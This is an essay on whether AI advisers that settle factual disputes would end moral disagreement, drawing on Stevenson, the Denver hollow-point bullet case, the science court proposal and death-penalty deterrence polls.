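# Whether AI advisers that settle the facts would end moral disagreement

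## Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Moral disagreement is disagreement about what is right or wrong, or about what matters and how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and meat-eating as standard examples. People on opposite sides of such questions usually also hold different beliefs about the world, such as what a law would do, whom it would hurt, and what would happen without it. An AI adviser is an AI system that a person consults about facts, forecasts or moral questions before deciding. If everyone in such a dispute had a capable AI adviser, and all the advisers agreed on every fact, part of the disagreement would probably disappear. How large a part depends on how much of the disagreement was about facts, and people in the middle of a dispute are often poor judges of that.

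Suppose Ruth opposes a proposal to let doctors end the life of a terminally ill patient who asks for it, and Martin supports it. Ruth may expect relatives and hospitals to press elderly patients into asking, while Martin expects safeguards to prevent nearly all such cases. If that is their only disagreement, good evidence from places that already have such a law could end it. But they may expect the same number of pressured patients and differ because Ruth thinks it wrong to end an innocent life even at the patient's own request, whereas Martin thinks a dying person has the right to choose. Statistics about safeguards are irrelevant to that disagreement. Or they may differ in both ways, which is probably the usual case. Ruth may then talk mostly about pressure on the elderly, because Martin might accept that argument, and still oppose the law after learning that the risk is tiny.

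### Belief and attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave this distinction its best-known form in *Ethics and Language* (1944). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, two people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true and at least one of them wants to change that. For example, Smith and Jones want to celebrate their anniversary on the right date, but Smith thinks it is in June and Jones thinks it is in July. Two people disagree in attitude when their attitudes for and against things cannot all be satisfied. For example, Smith wants to dine somewhere with music and Jones wants a quiet restaurant. They may know everything about both restaurants and still disagree about where to eat.

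Stevenson's example of a moral dispute is an argument over wages between a union and a company. The two sides may disagree about how far the cost of living has risen, how much the workers suffer on their present pay, and whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. Those are disagreements in belief. The two sides also disagree in attitude, because the union is for higher wages and the company is against them. Stevenson thought that nearly all moral problems mix the two kinds of disagreement, and that the disagreement in attitude is what makes them moral problems. So the moral issue stays open if the negotiators agree on every fact but still have different aims, and it is over once they agree on the wage, even though they may go on arguing about the cost of living.

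Beliefs and attitudes also affect each other. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of employees who learn what their chief executive earns and begin to disapprove of her. Attitudes can also change beliefs, as when people who want one more beer convince themselves that the pub is still open. So an adviser that corrects a belief may also change an attitude, and a person with a strong attitude may reject the correction.

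Stevenson held that moral judgements consist at least partly of attitudes. Many philosophers reject that view, and the philosopher Pamela Robinson uses a division that does not depend on it. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, considers how an imagined all-purpose AI system should decide when the people whom its decisions affect disagree. She distinguishes three cases:

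- Descriptive disagreement: Alice and Bob both want to go to the cinema, but Alice thinks that it is open and Bob thinks that it is closed.
- Preference disagreement: Carla and Dan want to take a holiday together, and she wants to ski while he wants to snorkel. They do not disagree about any fact.
- Moral disagreement: Emma thinks that she and Fred ought to give their holiday money to charity, because people with means have a strong obligation to help those in need. Fred thinks that there is no such obligation.

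Robinson separates these disagreements because they call for different treatment. With the cinema, the aim is to get the truth. When it is unclear whether the cinema is open, a system can treat Alice's and Bob's opinions as evidence, but once the cinema is known to be closed, it can ignore Alice's. With the holiday, there is no truth about whether skiing beats snorkelling, so the sensible aim is a fair compromise. It is not obvious what to aim for with Emma and Fred. One could apply a moral theory, look for a compromise, or treat their disagreement as evidence about what morality requires.

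Robinson stipulates that Emma and Fred would equally like to go on holiday, and that both want to go only if going is morally permissible. Neither is selfish or insincere, yet they still disagree. A full account of what the charity would do with the money would not end their disagreement if Fred already believes that the charity would do a great deal of good with it.

Robinson assumes that Emma and Fred have conflicting beliefs about a moral truth, while Stevenson would say that they have conflicting attitudes. The question about AI advisers can be answered without settling this old argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people on both sides accept that clashes of desire typically accompany moral disagreements and that conflicts of non-moral belief often cause them. Here, a factual disagreement is a dispute about how things are, what causes what, or what will happen.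 A value disagreement is a dispute about what matters, or how much, that survives agreement on the facts. Ski-or-snorkel conflicts fall outside both definitions, since neither Carla nor Dan thinks the other is making a mistake.

### The fixed-facts test

Under the second definition, the test is whether the two sides would still disagree if they held the same relevant factual beliefs. If they would, at least some of the disagreement is about values; otherwise, it is factual. One can apply this fixed-facts test to oneself, pose it to other people in a survey, or look for groups whose factual beliefs already match.

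Anthropologists had described many societies with unfamiliar moral codes, but the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt found that their reports seldom gave enough detail to tell whether an unfamiliar practice came from different values or from different beliefs, for example about religion or the cosmos. So around 1950, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* recounts, he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, kept them on a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. An informant told Brandt that nobody objected.

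Brandt expected white Americans to object, and he looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. The Hopi did not think animals were unable to feel pain, or that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife. He found no other belief that would explain it, and concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has raised two objections to this. Her general one is that an act takes its meaning from the culture around it, so an outsider can never be certain that both groups are judging the same thing. She borrows the psychologist Karl Duncker's example of a society in which children kill their aged parents. If the children believe that they are sparing the parents a slow death or securing them a happier afterlife, they are not doing what a person who kills a parent for an inheritance does. This is a fair warning, but it is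 too strong as a general rule, because it would also prevent anyone from showing that two cultures agree, and people do manage to trade and negotiate across cultures. Her narrower objection is more serious. Brandt spoke to a small number of Hopi, and he took for granted what white Americans felt, although American parents also give children pets that the children neglect, and plenty of Americans are untroubled by slaughterhouses. His evidence therefore rules out the obvious factual explanations for what his informants said, but it is much weaker support for the claim of a broad moral gap between two peoples.

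Later researchers used larger samples and controlled the facts more tightly. Peng, Doris, Nichols and Stich gave American and Chinese participants a story in which a police chief and a judge knowingly jail an innocent man to prevent an ethnic riot. Most of the Americans condemned the officials, and the Chinese participants were significantly less likely to. The groups did not differ significantly on some factual beliefs the researchers checked, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether a riot would harm the minority. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had earlier sent letters from an invented job applicant to hundreds of employers across the United States. In one version he admitted killing a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were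 more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer but not to the thief.

Every employer who got the manslaughter letter read the same facts, which makes this close to a fixed-facts test. But a southern employer may also have thought the man less likely to be violent again, and that is a factual belief. Brandt had the same difficulty, because a researcher can match only the beliefs that he or she thinks to ask about. Words like "insult" make the matching harder because they both describe a remark and evaluate it. Two people who agree that a remark was an insult may still disagree about some of the bare facts, or they may share a value judgment as well as the facts.

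The test is also weaker than one philosophers often use, which is whether a disagreement is "radical", meaning that it would persist even if the parties were free of ignorance, bias and bad reasoning. A dispute can survive the fixed-facts test and still end after more careful thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it premature to estimate confidently how much moral disagreement is radical, since there is no agreed list of what counts as a shortcoming. The fixed-facts test avoids that problem because it corrects only for ignorance of the facts. Philosophers disagree about how many disputes would survive even this test. Richard Boyd expected that almost no ordinary ones would, while Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticises the habit of blaming false moral beliefs on ignorance of non-moral facts.

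### A threshold model

Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser objected to the use of Nisbett and Cohen's work, arguing that northerners and southerners differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence, which is not in itself a disagreement. Whether a difference of degree produces a disagreement depends on the facts. The model below is this report's own illustration of how, using invented numbers.

A policy would save *x* lives a year at some cost to liberty. Ann supports it if *x* is above a threshold of 20. Ben minds the loss of liberty more, so his threshold is 40. Once Ann and Ben accept the same value of *x*, they disagree only if 20 < *x* ≤ 40. Below that range both oppose the policy, and above it both support it.

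| Ann's and Ben's thresholds | What they believed *x* to be | Positions before | True *x* | Positions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 50 and 10 | Ann for, Ben against | 30 | Both for |
| 20 and 40 | 30 and 30 | Ann for, Ben against | 45 | Both for |
| 20 and 40 | 45 and 45 | Both for | 30 | Ann for, Ben against |

When the thresholds are equal, the dispute is purely factual, and learning that *x* is 30 ends it. Any figure that all parties accepted would also end it, even a false one. Agreement among advisers is therefore enough to end a purely factual dispute, whether or not the advisers are right.

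If Ann's threshold is 20 lives saved and Ben's is 40, learning that the policy saves 45 ends their dispute without changing their values. Ben still cares more about liberty than Ann does, and they would disagree about the policy again if the number fell to 35.

In the last row, Ann and Ben agree at first only because both have the number wrong, and learning the truth makes them disagree. People who hope that better information will bring harmony tend to forget this case. The model doesn't show how common it is.

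The first two rows also show how easily an observer can misread a dispute, since in both rows Ann supports the policy and Ben opposes it before the news. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher has to ask Ben whether he would support the policy if it saved a given number of lives, and his answer tests for a difference in values only at that number. If the number is 50, Ben says yes in both situations, so if his threshold is 40, the researcher would wrongly conclude that he and Ann have the same values. If the number is 30, he says yes if his threshold is 20 and no if it is 40.

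In larger groups, agreement on the facts changes how many people support a policy more often than it produces unanimity. If ten people have thresholds of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and all accept that the policy saves 35 lives, three support it and seven oppose it. At 75 lives, seven support it and three oppose it. They are unanimous only if the figure is above 100, or is 10 or less. Some people may also be in absolute opposition, meaning they have no threshold and oppose the policy whatever its consequences. If one of the ten is, the group can never be unanimous in favour, though it can still be unanimous against.

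The model simplifies real disputes in two ways. It assumes that Ann and Ben agree on how much liberty is lost, when they might well disagree. It also holds their thresholds fixed as the facts change, but Stevenson's point that beliefs affect attitudes suggests that the thresholds will sometimes change too. For example, Ben may learn who the 30 people are and lower his threshold to 25.

### What counts as "every fact"

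The supposition that all advisers agree on every fact can mean quite different things.

In the narrowest sense, "the facts" are present, measurable ones, such as whether a cinema is open, what a company earned last year, or how many patients asked for euthanasia under an existing law. Competent advisers with the same data should agree on most of these, and many people could already look them up.

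Settling forecasts and causal claims is a larger step. Ruth and Martin want to know what would happen if their own country changed its law, and no record contains the answer. An adviser can often honestly give them only a probability, so advisers may agree only on how uncertain everyone should be. People who accept the same probability can still disagree about the policy. Suppose that all advisers give the policy an even chance of saving 60 lives and an even chance of saving none, and that Ann and Ben now both have a threshold of 20. Ann supports the policy because she goes by the average, which is 30. Ben opposes it because he will not give up liberty without a nine-in-ten chance of saving more than 20 lives. They differ only over how much risk of a useless sacrifice is acceptable, which is a value disagreement by the definitions above.

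The widest reading of "the facts" includes contested matters, such as which beings are conscious, whether there is an afterlife, or when a human life begins. These look like factual questions, but no method for answering them is generally accepted, and the answers may matter a great deal morally. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Why We Disagree on Matters of Conscience* describes two people who both hold human life sacred but take different sides on abortion. They might do so because they disagree about whether a fetus is already a human being in the sense that matters. Biologists can describe fetal development in full detail without settling that question, which may concern a fact that nobody has established or a value judgement that only sounds like a fact.

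With a broader definition of "fact", agreement on every fact would remove more moral disagreement, but it is harder to believe that the advisers would reach that agreement. Agreement on contested matters also does not guarantee moral agreement. Brandt's informants accepted that the birds felt pain, yet the moral disagreement remained.

"Every fact" here has to mean every non-moral fact. If there are moral truths, "Emma ought to give her holiday money away" may be one of them. Robinson counts such truths as moral facts, and she uses the term loosely enough to cover some views on which what is moral depends on a culture's practices. If advisers settled moral facts too, they would settle every moral question, and factual agreement would end moral disagreement by definition. Including moral facts would also assume that there are some, and people who deny this can still ask whether advisers would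 end moral disagreement. Whether capable advisers would also agree on moral questions is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

### Who agrees, and on what

Agreement among AI advisers is easily confused with agreement among the people they advise, and agreement about the facts with agreement about what to do. Even if the advisers agree with one another, the people they advise may still disagree about the facts, and people who agree about the facts may still disagree about what to do.

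Suppose again that Ann's threshold is 20 lives and Ben's is 40, and that both advisers report that the policy saves 45. If Ann and Ben believe them, both support the policy. If Ben distrusts his adviser and still believes the figure is 30, he opposes it, and the dispute continues even though the advisers agree. If Ann and Ben both accept a figure of 30 instead, they agree on the facts, but Ann supports the policy and Ben opposes it. Only this last case is residual disagreement, meaning the moral disagreement that remains once people have settled their factual disputes. Ben's distrust is a separate problem, about whether people believe good advice.

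People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the facts or on values. Ann may think that the policy saves 60 lives a year and Ben that it saves 90, but they have no reason to settle the difference, because both support the policy. Stevenson had this situation in mind when he wrote that an ethical issue can end while beliefs "still remain debatable". People with different values can also agree to a vote, or to a weaker version of the policy that restricts liberty less, and keep the peace without changing their minds. Robinson grants that deliberation can leave people better informed and sometimes bring them to a consensus, but she expects that where it brings no consensus, better-informed people who still disagree will need such procedures.

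## Denver's police ammunition: a dispute settled by separating facts from values

In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, which it said did not reliably prevent a person who had been shot from firing back. The police chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact. Supporters said these would stop people more effectively, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were the outlawed "dum-dum" bullets under another name and caused far worse injuries. A proposed law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned the police from using them.

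The city held public hearings, and both sides brought in ballistics experts, but this did not help. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman explained why in *Science* in 1976, and Robyn Dawes retells their account in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets, and choosing a bullet depends both on what it does to a body, which is a question for ballistics, and on what police bullets ought to do, which is a question of policy. Council members were therefore judging ballistics, which they knew little about, while ballistics experts were making social policy. An expert who called the hollow-point the better bullet was relying on some view of how much injury is worth inflicting to protect an officer, and the other side's expert had a different view.

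### Weights from policymakers, ratings from experts

Hammond and Adelman separated the question of what mattered in a bullet from the question of how each bullet performed. They learned from the policymakers that three things mattered: stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated real bullets on each factor, with no say from the policymakers, but did not help decide how much each factor should count.

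Hammond usually inferred how much each factor mattered to a person from that person's judgements. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the technique. A person judges many cases, and a regression finds the weights on each case's features that best reproduce those judgements. In the bullet dispute, a council member would rate the acceptability of a few dozen imaginary bullets, each described only by three scores. If her ratings rose steeply with stopping effectiveness and barely changed with injury, she would be giving stopping effectiveness a heavy weight, whatever she had said at the hearing. Hammond and a colleague, Berndt Brehmer, also wrote POLICY, a computer program that let people see their own weights, compare them with an opponent's, and find out what changing them would do.

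Hammond's group had found another reason to make weights explicit. In laboratory experiments, pairs of people who had learned to weigh the same evidence differently worked through a series of problems together. Their weights moved closer over time, but they kept disagreeing because each applied the new weights less consistently. Inconsistency eventually caused more of the conflict than the difference in weights did. The experiments show that two people can agree in principle and still disagree about case after case. Such a disagreement is neither factual nor about values. Because the problems had correct answers, the experiments do not show how people with different values behave.

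Denver's policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed weighting the three dimensions equally. They added up each bullet's weighted ratings and chose the bullet with the highest total. By their account, it had greater stopping effectiveness than the standard bullet and was less likely to cause injury or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point the police had recommended. They reported that the City Council and "all other parties concerned" accepted it, and that the police were using it.

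Dawes took the case as support for a broader claim that experts are much better at picking out and coding relevant information than at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the doctors' coded features did. On this view, the Denver experts did what they were good at, which was coding the information, and their judgments were then combined arithmetically.

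### Three invented bullets

Suppose experts score three bullets from 0 to 100 on each dimension. Higher is always better, so a high injury score means little injury. Bullet A is the standard round, B is the one the police want, and C is one nobody has proposed. An officer puts 60% of the weight on stopping and 20% on each of the other two dimensions. An objector puts 60% on injury and 20% on each of the other two.

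| Bullet | Stopping | Injury | Bystanders | Officer's total | Objector's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 40 | 36 | 44 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 30 | 58 | 34 |
| C | 75 | 60 | 70 | 71 | 65 |

If only A and B are available, the officer wants B and the objector wants A. They accept every score in the table, so a ballistics expert couldn't resolve their disagreement. Equal weights would decide the matter for B, 43 to 40, but the objector would still want A.

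With C available, both prefer it, even though their weights are as far apart as before. C is better than A on all three dimensions, so it beats A under any weights. B is slightly better than C at stopping people, so an officer who cared almost only about stopping would still choose B. If the other two dimensions shared the remaining weight equally, stopping would need more than 89% of the total for B to win.

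### Why it worked in Denver

The three-bullet case has most of the features that made the Denver dispute easy to settle. Both sides wanted the same things from a bullet but weighted them differently. Many bullets were available, and one was better than the existing ammunition on everything either side cared about. Nobody had a reason to look for it while the choice was between the round-nosed bullet and the chief's hollow-point.

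The ratings also showed that a bullet could have more stopping power and do less harm. The two sides had assumed otherwise, so they had less to disagree about than they had supposed. The experts' ratings of serious injury and of harm to bystanders were both closely tied to how deeply a bullet penetrates, while stopping effectiveness was mostly related to the width of the entry wound. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were left once one discarded every bullet that another beat on either stopping or harm and at least matched on the other. Any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. But choosing among them meant giving up some stopping power for less harm, or the reverse, and the policymakers' values would still have led them to disagree about that.

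Dawes also explains why a crude compromise over weights could work so well. When two qualities are unrelated, counting one double ranks the options much the same as counting the other double (the two totals have a correlation of 0.8). But when more of one quality reliably means less of the other, the ranking depends almost entirely on the weights, and a compromise satisfies nobody. Equal weights were also not quite neutral in Denver. Injury and bystander harm rose and fell together across the bullets, so counting them separately gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power.

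The claim that all parties accepted the result comes from the researchers who brought it about, and at least one opponent was still building a case late in 1975. That November, Paust (1975) wrote from the University of Houston's law college to the ACLU of Colorado about the "new proposed Denver bullet" (*Letter from Paust to Town RE: Denver Police Bullet and DOJ Report*). He did not say who had proposed it, so it may not have been Hammond and Adelman's. He calculated that it would transfer about 3.6 times as much energy to the body as a normal .38 round, and he cited the forensic pathologist Vincent Di Maio's finding that the more energy a bullet loses in the body, the worse the wound. National research did not answer this objection. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a federal study, set out to compare cartridges by their potential to incapacitate people, and Paust complained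 that the Justice Department's report on stopping power did not address wounds.

Paust objected to the ratings, the half of the method that was supposed to be uncontroversial. The Denver experts' ratings of serious injury followed penetration, while Paust measured injury by energy. A bullet that stops inside the body penetrates less than one that passes through, but it leaves all its energy there, so the two measures can rank the same bullets in opposite orders. If the objector in the example adopted Paust's measure and cut C's injury score from 60 to 20, C's total for her would fall from 65 to 41, and she would go back to bullet A. Part of that disagreement is about ballistics, but part is about which kind of harm counts as "serious injury", and ballistics experts cannot settle that for her.

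### A court for facts

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a permanent institution for separating facts from policy, which journalists later named the "science court". Experts on opposite sides of a public controversy would submit factual claims to a referee, who would list the claims both sides accepted and try to narrow the rest. The two sides would then argue the remaining claims before scientists with no stake in the matter, who would report on the facts and make no policy recommendation. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who independently proposed much the same thing, gives the example of a nuclear power plant. A court could rule on how many cancers a year the plant will cause, but it has no special standing to say how many the public should accept in exchange for the electricity.

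According to Mazur's *The Science Court* (1993), a task force under President Ford worked out a procedure for the science court, about 250 people attended a colloquium on it in Virginia, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the idea's most famous critic, came to support a trial. By January 1977, the leaders of the major American scientific societies had endorsed one. Jimmy Carter then took office with other priorities, and the large trial never took place.

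Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values in a live controversy, and Mazur tested this on a small scale. Citizens' groups in New York and Minnesota were fighting new high-voltage power lines, partly because they feared the electromagnetic fields and partly because of concerns about farmers' land, nuclear power and distrust of the utilities. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, by Mazur, Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, describes how Mazur refereed between Marino and Becker, two scientists who opposed the lines, and four experts who thought the fields were harmless. The two sides had been in the same controversy for three years with almost no direct contact.

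In their first list, Marino and Becker claimed that such fields can affect the human body, that the fields from the lines probably would, and that nobody can show any such effect to be harmless. The other experts objected that these claims were impossible to test. Refuting the claim that fields *can* have effects would require proving that they have none of any kind. In the revised list, Marino and Becker claimed that people who had lived for as little as five years with the field of a 765-kilovolt line would differ from a comparison group in growth, signs of stress, nervous and heart function, and behaviour, and they gave examples of how to measure each. Two of the four experts found this specific enough to disagree with, one wanted it more precise still, and one did not comment. The exchange also made clear that one expert had never held a view that Marino and Becker attributed to him.

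The referee separated the factual claims from the question of whether to build the lines, but nobody answered the claims because the experts who favoured the lines refused to debate. One feared that a hearing would lend Marino's arguments credibility, and another that an untried court might "go wrong". Mazur later found the same pattern in every such exercise, including hearings that Kantrowitz ran at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemical leaks at Love Canal and on the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. The side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. Once the two sides compared positions, they disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected, and existing data could not resolve the few disputes left. Mazur concluded that the court did not need judges, who would only have ruled that nobody yet knew the answer.

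### Apple juice and the burden of proof

A science court's ruling that the answer is unknown can still influence public opinion. Mazur, Marino and Becker imagine an opponent of apple juice who claims that drinking five gallons a year harms people. To reject the claim, the court would need evidence that this amount has no effect on any kind of illness or death, which is close to impossible to get. Even for the illnesses that researchers had studied, they could say only that they had found no harm, not that none existed. The court would neither endorse nor reject the claim, and the public might conclude that apple juice was suspect.

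The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has to prove what. Apple juice stays on sale if products are acceptable until someone shows that they are harmful, but it is withdrawn, along with nearly everything else, if products are unacceptable until someone shows that they are safe. More precise wording doesn't remove the difficulty. By a common convention, a result counts as statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Suppose a study of people exposed to radiation finds extra colon cancers, and the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance is 6%. A court that followed the convention would have to reject the claim that radiation causes more cancers, although the result plainly suggests that it does.

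The philosopher Richard Rudner had argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists in general make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

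The philosopher Heather Douglas extends the argument to the recording of data. Her main example in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Calling doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer and risks weak regulation, while calling them cancerous risks needless regulation. One industry-sponsored re-examination helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Douglas thinks that scientists classifying doubtful slides should consider which error would be worse, and that this requires a view about human health and economic costs. If she is right, a panel that reports only "the facts" has already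 made some value judgements.

Mazur replied to such critics that values run through all discourse, but he thought they cause trouble only when the contending sides do not share them and when they are large enough to affect a decision. That standard is sensible, and by it values did cause trouble in reading the rat slides, because the industries that paid for regulation and the people who drank the water had different interests in how to count doubtful slides. Values may also have caused trouble in the Denver injury ratings, if Paust's measure was the one the objectors cared about.

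### Leaving the cut-off to the principal

The obvious reply is that an adviser can report that a hypothesis has, say, an 8% chance of being true, without accepting or rejecting it. Its principal, the person it advises, then decides whether 8% is too much. Principals who set their limits at 5% and 10% will disagree openly about how much risk to accept. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, a later paper on the theme of the Denver study, supports this reply. It argues that needless disputes arise when people fail to treat uncertainty explicitly and so mix questions of fact with questions of value.

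The reply works well for apple juice, because the adviser can say that the chance of a serious effect is tiny and let people drink what they like, without anyone having to prove that there is no harm. It also works for the 6% result, because the adviser can report how strongly the study supports a link without ruling for or against one.

Rudner had anticipated this reply and rejected it, arguing that to report a probability of 8% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 8%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Douglas agrees that reporting uncertainty only moves the value judgement to an earlier step, where it is harder to see. Their conclusion does not seem to follow, because an adviser can give its best estimate without deciding that the estimate is certain enough to act on, just as a bookmaker can quote odds without caring who wins.

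Asking experts for probabilities instead of yes-or-no classifications can also reduce the effect of their judgements. Suppose that, of 50 rats, 10 clearly have tumours, 30 clearly do not, and 10 are doubtful. If one pathologist counts the doubtful cases as non-cancerous and another counts them as cancerous, they will report cancer rates of 20% and 40%. If they instead put the probability that each doubtful case is cancerous at 30% and 70%, their estimates are 26% and 34%. The difference between these estimates still matters to a decision-maker whose cut-off is 30%, but for most it no longer does.

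Douglas's practical objections are harder to dismiss. Epidemiologists often take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows how unreliable. An adviser can't honestly estimate an error rate that nobody has measured, although it can say so and show how the answer would change under different guesses. But any real study involves many such choices. Ten of them with two options each give 1,024 versions of the result. An AI adviser might be able to compute them all, but the people it advises wouldn't read them.

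The adviser therefore has to choose what to show. It could do that without bringing in its own values by showing each principal the choices that would change that principal's decision. A principal who is very worried about cancer would hear a lot about the doubtful slides, and one worried about the cost of regulation might hear about the death certificates. Two advisers could do this while agreeing on every underlying fact, and their principals might still compare notes and think the advisers disagreed.

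## The death penalty: opinion when the deterrence question is answered

Denver's dispute eased once ballistics ratings showed that a bullet could stop people more reliably and injure them less. The argument over the death penalty also involves a factual dispute, over whether executions deter murder. Supporters often say that the threat of execution stops some people from killing. Opponents often reply that a long prison sentence would have stopped the same people. Research could in principle show whether executions deter murder, but not what a murderer deserves, as Radelet and Akers (1996) point out in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*. The death penalty is therefore well suited to the fixed-facts test, and pollsters have put versions of the test to Americans since the 1980s.

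### What the evidence can show

In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States between 1933 and 1969 prevented eight murders. Robert Bork, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, cited the result in defence of the death penalty. A panel appointed by the National Academy of Sciences strongly criticised Ehrlich's methods. Stephen Layson, a student of Ehrlich's, later estimated that each execution prevented about 18 murders, and his work drew similar criticism. Most other researchers had found that the death penalty and long imprisonment have virtually the same effect on the murder rate.

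Radelet and Akers surveyed the 70 current and living former presidents of three American scholarly societies for criminology and law, asking them to answer from the research and not from their opinion of the death penalty. Of the 67 who replied, 84% said that the death penalty does not lower the murder rate. Only 41% of the American public agreed in a 1991 Gallup poll.

In 2012, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that existing studies are uninformative about whether capital punishment raises the murder rate, lowers it or has no effect on it. The committee recommended against using them to decide policy. Its first main criticism was that the researchers had ignored the other punishments states impose on murderers, so they could not tell how much the threat of execution adds to the threat of life in prison. Its second was that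 they had relied on guesses about how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution. The committee's conclusion doesn't help opponents of the death penalty much either, because a lack of evidence for deterrence doesn't show that executions fail to deter.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why it is hard to tell whether executions deter murder. Suppose a state has about 500 murders a year, the number commonly rises or falls by 40 for reasons unrelated to punishment, and the state executes two people a year. If Ehrlich was right, those executions prevent 16 murders a year, an effect that would be hard to see among ordinary swings of 40.

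AI advisers would work from the same records, and they might all agree on a range of possible effects that includes zero. The people they advise would then lack the answer that both sides claim to have. Pollsters can avoid this problem by telling people to suppose that the answer is known.

### Supposing that executions do not deter

In 1991 Gallup asked people who favoured the death penalty whether they would favour or oppose it if new evidence showed that it neither deters murder nor lowers the murder rate. Gallup had asked a similar question in 1986, and in 1991 it also asked about support for the death penalty if life imprisonment without parole were available. Radelet and Akers give the results as shares of all respondents.

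| Year | What respondents had to suppose | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | No deterrent effect | 70% | 51% |
| 1991 | No deterrent effect | 76% | 52% |
| 1991 | Life without parole is available | 76% | 53% |

Radelet and Akers conclude that belief in deterrence is a major factor in support for the death penalty. But about 68% of supporters in 1991 and nearly three-quarters in 1986 still supported it on hearing that it is not a deterrent, assuming that no opponents changed sides. This suggests that deterrence was not essential for most supporters.

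The poll also illustrates how accepting the same fact can increase disagreement. Before the question, about three in four Americans were on the same side. If respondents predicted their own reactions correctly, learning that executions do not deter would have split the country almost evenly.

Parole is a separate factual question. Many people wrongly believe that a murderer who escapes execution will be free after a short sentence, and some of their support for the death penalty is really a wish to keep murderers locked up. Zeisel and Gallup (1989), in *Death Penalty Sentiment in the United States*, estimated that about a third of supporters might give up their position if the alternative were life without parole *and* they were convinced that executions do not deter. In 1991, about three in ten supporters changed their position when asked to suppose either one alone. The comparison is rough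 because the figures come from different years, but it suggests that much the same people would be persuaded by either. The other two-thirds of supporters seem to want murderers executed regardless of deterrence or parole. Zeisel and Gallup concluded that opinion on the death penalty depends mainly on moral rather than practical considerations.

Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, came to a similar view from a longer questionnaire. They surveyed 500 residents of northern California, of whom 58.8% supported the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. Respondents generally knew little about the relevant facts, and they said their attitude would stay the same even if their beliefs about deterrence were wrong.

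Respondents also tended to endorse every reason on their own side. 82% of supporters but only 3% of opponents agreed that the country needs capital punishment "to show criminals that we really mean business" about crime. Ellsworth and Ross suspected that many people do not reach their position from reasons, and that it may be an emotional expression of how they see themselves politically. If so, agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire is poor evidence that the reason matters to the person's position.

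People answer differently when they have to supply the reasons themselves. When Gallup asked supporters in 1991 why they favoured the death penalty, 50% gave an "eye for an eye" answer and only 13% mentioned deterrence. By 2014 those shares had fallen to 35% and 6%. Opponents mention deterrence even less. In 2003, 46% of them told Gallup that it is wrong to take a life, 25% that courts may convict the wrong person, and 4% that the penalty does not deter.

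### Imagined facts and believed facts

A weakness of these questions is that people may not really imagine the facts being different. A supporter who has always thought it obvious that criminals fear death can say "suppose they don't" without feeling any less sure that they do. He will then report that he would keep his position, though he has not really considered the alternative. People can also err the other way, telling a pollster that new evidence would change their minds when it would not, because saying so is easy and sounds open-minded.

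The wording of the questions also leaves some facts open. A respondent who supposes that executions deter nobody may still believe that they save money or stop a murderer from killing again. Gallup also asks supporters to consider only one value, zero lives saved. An opponent asked to suppose that executions do deter would need to know how many murders each one prevents. She might accept the death penalty if each execution prevented 18 murders, as Layson estimated, but reject it if it took ten executions to prevent one.

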